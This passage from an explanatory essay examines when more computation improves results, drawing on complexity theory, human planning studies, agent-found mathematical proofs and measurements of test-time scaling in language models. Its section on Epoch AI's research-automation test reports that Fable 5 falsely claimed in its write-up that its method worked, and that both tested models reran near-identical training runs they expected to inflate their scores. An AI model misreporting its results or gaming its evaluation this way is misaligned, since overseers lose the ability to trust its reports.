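Another proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 shows that, if P differs from NP, many hard problems have no efficient method that comes almost as close to the optimum as approximate routes do.

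The proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose someone has to colour a set of points, and each line between two points carries a rule that fixes one point's colour once they have chosen the other's. If some colouring obeys every rule, they can find it easily by trying each colour for the first point and following the lines from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if even the best colouring breaks a few rules. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to find a colouring that obeys 1% of the rules, even when one exists that obeys 99%.

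The theorem matters because researchers had already shown that many other results would follow from it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that under the theorem, it is NP-hard to approximate a wide range of optimisation problems even slightly better than semidefinite programming does. This standard technique replaces yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities, solves the resulting easier problem, and converts the solution back into choices.

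Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that as many feuding pairs as possible sit apart. Seating people at random separates half the pairs on average. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8% of the highest possible number. If P differs from NP and the unique games conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee 88%.

On such a problem, an agent with a much faster computer can't guarantee a much better result for every large party. But it could still do better for most actual parties, because 87.8% is only the worst-case guarantee. With 30 guests, a computer can check all 537 million seating plans.

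Accepting a worse answer doesn't always make the search easier. In September 2026, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students published a related proof about graph colouring, which also applies to exam timetables. Even if three time slots are enough to keep any student from having two exams at once, it is still NP-hard to find a timetable that works with ten slots, or with any other fixed number above three. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that the team released its 95-page paper three days after hearing that OpenAI might announce a stronger result, which it did in October. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) also covers the race.

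### What looking further ahead does for people

No one can give a person 1,000 times more computation, but researchers can measure what happens when people plan further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so players have plenty of room to look ahead.

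The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves. The model quickly evaluates a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, then searches ahead along the most promising lines of play. It also misses a pattern now and then, as people do. The researchers could use the fitted model to estimate how far ahead each person planned, how often they overlooked something, and how well they judged positions.

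Thirty people practised over five sessions and improved by 90 points on the Elo rating scale, enough for a player who used to score 50% against an opponent to score about 63%. The researchers attributed 46 of these points to fewer oversights and 36 to deeper planning. People's judgement of positions got slightly worse, which lost them about 7 points. These three changes explain about 75 of the 90 points.

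By the last session, people were planning about one move further ahead and playing faster, so the deeper planning didn't come from spending more time. The researchers suggest that players had learned to recognise the important patterns more easily, which let them consider more positions per second.

In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With 20 seconds they planned about 0.6 moves further ahead than with 5, but they didn't play any better. Given the researchers' figures, a true gain of more than about 17 Elo points would be surprising. The model suggests that people overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead.

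In several studies cited by Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, both novice and expert chess players tended to find better moves when they had more time. Russek and colleagues then used 12.5 million games from the website Lichess to examine whether players spend their time where it helps most.

For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish pick a move after a search of depth 1, and again after a search of depth 15. They defined

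**benefit of computation = chance of winning after the deep-search move – chance of winning after the shallow-search move**

and used the deep search to estimate both chances. In one position, the shallow search captured a pawn with the queen. The deep search found that this would allow the opponent to sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and offered to exchange queens instead. The benefit of computation was therefore large. When both searches choose the same move, it is zero.

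Players thought longer in positions where computation was more beneficial. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, they took about 0.67 seconds longer in games where each player had one minute, and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. The relationship was stronger for better players.

Players can't know the exact benefit of a deeper search without doing it, so the researchers also estimated how much a player could reasonably expect to gain from thinking. This estimate explained thinking times better than the exact benefit did. People thought for longer when deeper search might have changed their choice, even in positions where the shallow search had been right. Thinking longer in those positions is the right choice under the value of computation, which is based on what a player can expect to learn from a search before starting it.

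This is good evidence that people choose sensibly where to spend their time. But the correlation between benefit and thinking time within a game was weak, so players must often think hard about positions where it makes little difference. And the study compares positions with each other, so it doesn't show whether players think for the right length of time overall.

### Problems with partial payoffs, and problems without

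The benefit of extra search also depends on how useful a nearly right answer is. A delivery route that is 5% longer than the shortest one uses only about 5% more fuel. People who draw a route by eye on a puzzle with a few dozen cities usually come within several percent of the shortest, so more search could shorten their routes only slightly. Proving a theorem is closer to all-or-nothing, because a proof with a gap doesn't establish the theorem.

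Suppose that on a graded problem each try produces an answer worth anything from 0 to 100 points, all equally likely, and the searcher keeps the best one. On an all-or-nothing problem, one candidate in a million is worth 100 points and the rest are worth nothing. If the searcher never tries the same candidate twice, these are the average results:

| Tries | Graded problem | All-or-nothing problem |
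|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

With 1,000 tries, a person gets nearly the full score on the graded problem but almost no points on the other. Increasing that to a million tries adds a tenth of a point on the graded problem and 99.9 points on the other.

Extra computation doesn't help in this way on every all-or-nothing problem. It helps a great deal with problems just out of reach, but not with those far beyond it. Suppose the number of parcels varies from case to case. A computer that can check 2⁴⁰ loads solves every case with up to 40 parcels. One that is a thousand times faster, using the same method, also solves cases with 41 to 50 parcels, but it still can't solve those with 80.

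The same task can also allow partial success in one situation and be all-or-nothing in another. If the depot closes at six and the driver can make it only by the shortest route, a route that is 1% longer is as bad as one that is 50% longer. But a failed proof has some value to mathematicians if it contains a useful intermediate result.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, meaning that speeds in the fluid grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity if a smooth force acts on it.

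OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents found the proof. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents ran on a new internal model and could run code and message each other. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always keep flowing smoothly, and others tried to disprove it.

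After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model then spent 17 hours writing it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

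If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years of full-time work. They wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) on this problem, out of 300 billion on all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

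Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents in this enormous search relied heavily on an approach that Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed since 2021. While most researchers in the field were using computer simulations to look for singularities, Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba combined an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that contains a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force it required wasn't smooth. The agents still had to find a similar construction with a smooth force. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba's approach is the kind of new representation that Aenugu describes, and they had found it before the agents began searching.

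The quality of the model also mattered. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems with the earlier model. The new model was considerably more capable, and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of it during the search.

The rumour also helped by suggesting that the problem might be within reach. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were behind it. They had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to find a singularity in a version of the Euler equations with an outside force, and announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

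The two sides disagree about credit. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that its agents had solved the Euler problem in an entirely different way, although their Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says nobody there saw the pair's work before its release. The company thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it couldn't rule this out.

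The dispute affects how much of the result we can attribute to computation. If the pair's unpublished ideas reached the agents, the search was shorter than it looks. Even by OpenAI's account, the agents had a published method, a better model, and people choosing where to send them. They used the other 170 billion tokens mostly on attempts that failed, though they did reach a solution for Euler.

Running the same model on the same problem with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents would separate these contributions, but nobody has published that experiment. Using 10,000 agents probably isn't always necessary, since the Euler search took at most about 5,000 agent-hours. Any estimate of the minimum for Navier–Stokes would be a guess, because one successful search shows only that its budget was enough.

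### Whether small gains stay small

Gwern wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* in reply to the argument that computational difficulty will prevent AI from having large effects. According to this argument, most important tasks are in difficult classes such as NP-hard, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent would solve only slightly larger instances and earn only slightly more, which would make little difference in the long run.

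The writer Ramez Naam argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI with an intelligence of 2 can design one with an intelligence of only √2, or about 70% of its own. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a mind with 100% of its intelligence. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computation, although a capable agent could acquire more.

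A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes a better case for diminishing returns. Chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. The post argues that if designing better machines is like chess, each improvement will take exponentially more work, and machine intelligence will grow barely faster than linearly.

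But a steady rise in Elo isn't a small improvement in results. Suppose that each doubling of computation adds 50 points (an invented figure):

| Doublings | Rating advantage | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 57% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% |
| 5 | 250 | 81% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 99.7% |

Ten doublings of computation, about a thousandfold increase, take the program from even odds to winning nearly all the points. The next ten add only about five percentage points to its share. The returns look constant if we measure ratings, but if we measure the share of points won, they are large at first and then tiny.

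Gwern's strongest point is, similarly, that competition can make a small advantage valuable. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3,358, against a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever. The program's expected score against Carlsen would be 94%. If there were no draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Small advantages can matter outside games too. If a shipping company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million cuts its costs by 2% through better planning, its profit rises from $3 million to $4.9 million.

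The route through 1.9 million cities is harder to reconcile with Gwern's conclusion. It shows that a computer can find an excellent answer to an NP-hard problem. But ordinary software already gets within 0.05% of the optimum, so even unlimited computation can add almost nothing, however competitive the business. On graded problems like this one, the sceptics are right that more computation would add little, but wrong to blame NP-hardness.

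The seating problem also gives the sceptics some support, since no efficient method can guarantee more than about 88% of the optimum, although results in practice may be better. Their case is weaker in mathematics, where a search can take exponentially more computation than an easier one and still be worthwhile, because the first complete proof gets all the reward. The final step in settling the Navier–Stokes question cost a few million dollars, after the question had been open for decades.

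Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what happens when an agent uses its gains to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out three possibilities:

- **Fizzle.** Each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. If an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself, it gains log(w). Reinvesting that gain gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the gain rises from 6.908 to 6.915 and then stays there.
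- **Combustion.** AI speeds up economic growth gradually, because any one system contributes only a small part of the world's research.
- **Explosion.** An AI uses its abilities to get faster hardware and better algorithms, which make it better at finding further improvements.

Yudkowsky argues for the third. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although the later step brought large gains in ability. People have also never been able to use the benefits of farming, science or computers to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

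The evidence from evolution concerns how hard it is to find a better brain, not how much a given brain gains by searching for longer. That difference matters in several of the cases above. People who practised four-in-a-row improved more than those who had extra seconds to think, and pruning adds far more look-ahead than a faster computer does. These examples count against treating the fizzle as a general law, because its formula leaves out improvements in method.

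They don't show that improvements keep leading to further ones, though. An AI found OpenAI's new search method for the parcel problem, but with 100 parcels it only halves the number of steps, from 2⁵⁰ to 2⁴⁹. The much older trick of splitting the parcels into two groups cut the number by a factor of about a million billion.

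## Do AI systems choose better when they are given more thinking time?

Researchers can double how much an AI system thinks and leave almost everything else about it unchanged, which no one can do with a person. They keep the trained model as it is and change only its test-time computation, the amount it computes while answering. They usually measure this in tokens, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes.

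A model can use extra tokens to write a longer chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the ones before, or to make many separate attempts. If it makes separate attempts, a program that tests each answer, a vote among the answers, or another model can then pick one.

### Many attempts and a way to check them

If each attempt has a chance s of being right, it has a chance 1 – s of being wrong. When the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n is right is

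**1 – (1 – s)ⁿ**

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A right answer among 1,000 wrong ones is only useful if the selector can find it. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to some question 30% of the time, and the same wrong answer the other 70%:

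| Tries | A perfect checker finds the right answer | The right answer wins a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 11 | 98% | 8% |

More attempts make success almost certain if a checker can pick out the right answer, but if the model's most common answer is wrong, voting over more attempts makes it more consistently wrong. Even a checker that makes few mistakes can fail when right answers are rare. If one try in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 100, the first answer it accepts will be right only about 9% of the time.

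The formula also needs the right value of s for each problem, and an average can hide differences between problems. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 problems on the first try. If it has a 10% chance on each problem, it would solve about 65 of them with ten tries at each. If it always solves the same ten and never the other 90, it would still solve only ten with 1,000 tries at each.

### Measured curves

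In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers in each run. When a run became too long for a model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

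This table shows how much the models improved on average when their budget rose from the highest one that testers normally use. The last column divides the improvement by the number of doublings:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
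| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The total gain on TerminalBench is small only because the budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, they levelled off within the usual budget, and 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

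Newer models made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while most of the later ones kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models had improved mainly by solving harder problems and by solving them more reliably. The newer models used fewer tokens per solution on some tests but not on others.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports a similar change in cybersecurity. Until November 2025, many models' success rates levelled off quickly as they were given more tokens, so a larger budget mostly added expense. More recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, and each doubling of tokens raised their success rate by about the same number of points.

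If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points to the success rate, each further point takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. At the same rate, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. But tokens are cheap compared with an expert's time, and the average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10.

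AISI and the security company Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Stopping each run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest therefore gives the most solved tasks for the money, even though longer runs would succeed more often.

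AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from about 2 hours to about 14. One test, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

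### When a model can't tell whether it is right

AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of checking directly by telling the model, in half of the runs, whether each answer was right, so it could rule out wrong answers before trying again. In the other half, they only confirmed that they had received each answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without it.

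Even the 9.3 points are an overestimate, because the researchers gave the model credit for right answers that it later replaced with wrong ones. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most tests, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback made less difference (16.0 points against 12.7), presumably because the models could run the code themselves.

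More reasoning also does little to help models answer questions of fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on such questions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. On one set of questions, GPT-5 improved by a few per cent between low and medium effort but no further beyond medium, although its reasoning again more than doubled in length. Some models invented more facts when they reasoned for longer. If a model never learned when a minor politician was born and cannot look it up, its error is irreducible, as the driver's was when the traffic was unknown.

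Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a model would be poor at choosing among its own attempts at such work, though they don't show how much extra computation would help.

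Longer reasoning can help even when an AI system can't check its answer immediately. The forecasting bots on Metaculus scored higher when they reasoned for longer, although they had no way to check in advance whether a forecast would come true.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they think for longer. In one task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered with little reasoning. When it was asked to reason at length, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when irrelevant computer code replaced the probabilities. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier. In their written reasoning, models often reached the simple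 answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and tried to use them.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about them. Some relied on reasonable predictors at first, but shifted to misleading ones as they reasoned for longer. This resembles the overfitting that made regression less accurate than simple rules, and the remedy was similar. Most of the problem went away when the researchers included a few solved examples.

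The largest drop in accuracy that Gema and colleagues report is harder to interpret. They left the amount of reasoning up to the model, DeepSeek R1, collected five answers to each question, and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements in the question, the shortest answers were right 70% of the time and the longest 30%. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the extra length did not cause the error. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

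These tasks were designed to mislead, and the models date from 2025. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests. The models could have kept their first answer to the fruit question, so their lower accuracy there came from how they used the extra computation.

### Do models put their effort in the right places?

Psychologists have asked whether people think in the right way and for the right length of time. Two papers from 2026 address similar questions about language models.

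In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models 3,000 logic problems. Each problem listed between 3 and 16 variables and a series of trials, in which every variable was on or off and an outcome either happened or didn't. The models were given the rule, for example that the outcome happens only when two of the variables are both on, and had to work out which two. They could test every pair against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate pairs that didn't fit. The number of possible pairs rises from three with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

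The researchers tested DeepSeek R1 and a version of Qwen3, both trained to reason at length, along with two ordinary models from the same families. Another model classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample. All four models tended to test every pair when there were few variables and to switch to elimination as the number grew.

The models switched less when the outcome happened only if exactly one of the two variables was on, and the Qwen models hardly switched at all. Take a trial with 16 variables, eight of them on, in which the outcome happens. Under the "both on" rule, the answer must be one of the 28 pairs formed by those eight, so the model can ignore the other eight variables. Under the "exactly one" rule, 64 pairs remain, and any of the 16 variables could be in the answer. But when trials in which the outcome doesn't happen are also counted, the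 "exactly one" rule removes more pairs on average, about 60 of the 120 per trial compared with about 43 under the "both on" rule. Hu and colleagues suggest that elimination is less worthwhile under the "exactly one" rule because it removes pairs more slowly, which is true of this trial but not on average. Elimination is probably harder under this rule because the model has to keep track of separate pairs instead of a short list of variables.

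The paper also includes one comparison that varied only the computation. DeepSeek V3 did well on most problems when it could write out its reasoning, though less well on the "exactly one" rule with many variables. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy quickly fell to about chance or lower as variables were added. R1, with its longer reasoning, stayed close to perfect on every rule.

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from test-time computation even when models aren't trained to economise. Their results support only the weaker claim that the models adapted to the problem, as people did in the web game. The researchers did not assign a penalty to token use or calculate which strategy would have been best, and problem size explained only a small part of when the models switched strategies. The models may also have learned from human writing that elimination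 suits long lists.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared how people and six reasoning models spread their effort, mainly using 400 visual puzzles and 4,091 human attempts at them. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30).

People and models differed when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Many people seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of their failed attempts involved a median of only 16 changes to the grid. Others kept going and still failed, with a median of 79 changes in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful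 ones, even when the attempts were of similar length.

A set of questions about everyday physical and social situations gave a similar pattern. On a test of relational reasoning, Wang analysed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer in both groups. Each model tried each problem only once, so Wang compared models that succeeded with other models that failed, rather than repeated attempts by the same model.

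People and models have different incentives to stop thinking, so a difference in when they stop doesn't by itself show that people are better at judging when to stop. A person who gives up on a puzzle can use the time for something else, whereas a model trained with rewards for right answers and no penalty for length gains nothing by stopping while it still has any chance of success.

Developers can put a price on length. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a training method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model's reasoning according to

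**reward = ln(chance of the right answer with the reasoning / chance without it) – γ · number of tokens**

If the reasoning raises the chance from 20% to 80%, the first term is ln 4, or about 1.39. With γ at 0.001, that gain justifies using 1,000 tokens but not 2,000. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

To find out whether the long failures are wasteful, Wang proposes an experiment. Researchers would randomly assign a token budget B to each run, repeat every combination of model, problem and budget many times, and ask for an answer in the same way when the budget ran out. They could then estimate

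**P(right answer | researchers set B = b, model, problem)**

for each budget b. A model might be right 40% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 60% with 10,000, while its failures were still its longest runs. In that case, the persistence would be paying off. If accuracy stayed at 40%, the other 8,000 tokens would be wasted. Because chance would decide which runs got more tokens, this design would also settle whether longer reasoning makes answers worse or confused models simply write more.

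### Computation without the right idea

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether models could develop a new way of training language models that beat a strong existing one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

The yardstick was a method published in January in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Models usually learn from a single score for each attempt, which does not show them where they went wrong. The new method also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, so the model can learn from particular mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper.

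Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Its version also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it did.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, and predicted that this would inflate their scores. When a selector picks the best of many attempts using a noisy check, the extra computation raises the score without improving the method. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above it.

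In the formula for repeated attempts, s seems to have been very small. If a model has one chance in a million of thinking of the right method, 1,000 tries give it one chance in 1,000. Each try also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run an experiment to find out whether a training method works. The agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result had a published approach to start from and could check a proof step by step without waiting for an experiment.

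The models also had trouble carrying out the idea when they already knew it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, and Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text, still did not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the human method. Epoch AI tested only one invention and gave each model a single budget, so it is unclear how fast the results would have improved with a larger one.

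The AI company Prime Intellect found something similar when it let several models, including Fable 5 and Sol, do research without the internet. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined techniques that resembled published ones. But the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Some models therefore achieved much more than others with the same amount of computation.

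### Extra time is not a bigger mind

A model learns its ways of reasoning during training, so giving it more tokens to answer a question doesn't show how it would reason if it had also had more computation while learning. In the four-in-a-row experiments, people's play improved with practice but not with extra seconds to think.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks whether a model can make use of more computation than it used on any single task in training. If its training almost never involved more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on one problem, allowing it a million may not help, because it has never learned how to use the rest. Tillman thinks this limited early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. He believes that AI companies began to overcome the limit only in the past year, and perhaps only in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where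 a model can recognise small steps forward. If a model's results stop improving with more thinking time, the cause may therefore be how developers trained it rather than a lack of room for improvement.

Experiments that give the same model more thinking time are like running a slow machine's program on a faster machine. In Russell and Subramanian's example, doing that missed almost half of the possible improvement. To measure the full improvement, developers would have to train a new model for each amount of thinking time.

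Better training can also replace some thinking time. Clark describes a test in which a model must measure a material's properties with a simulator that may have the physics wrong, and the model isn't told this. When the physics is wrong, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are reliable at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models succeed only at their highest reasoning setting.

The software around a model also matters. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that the official software deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old moves. This article and MINT Research's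 *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) both report that Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote only a sixth as many tokens. Like the people who learned to look at the end circles first, it did much better with less computation.
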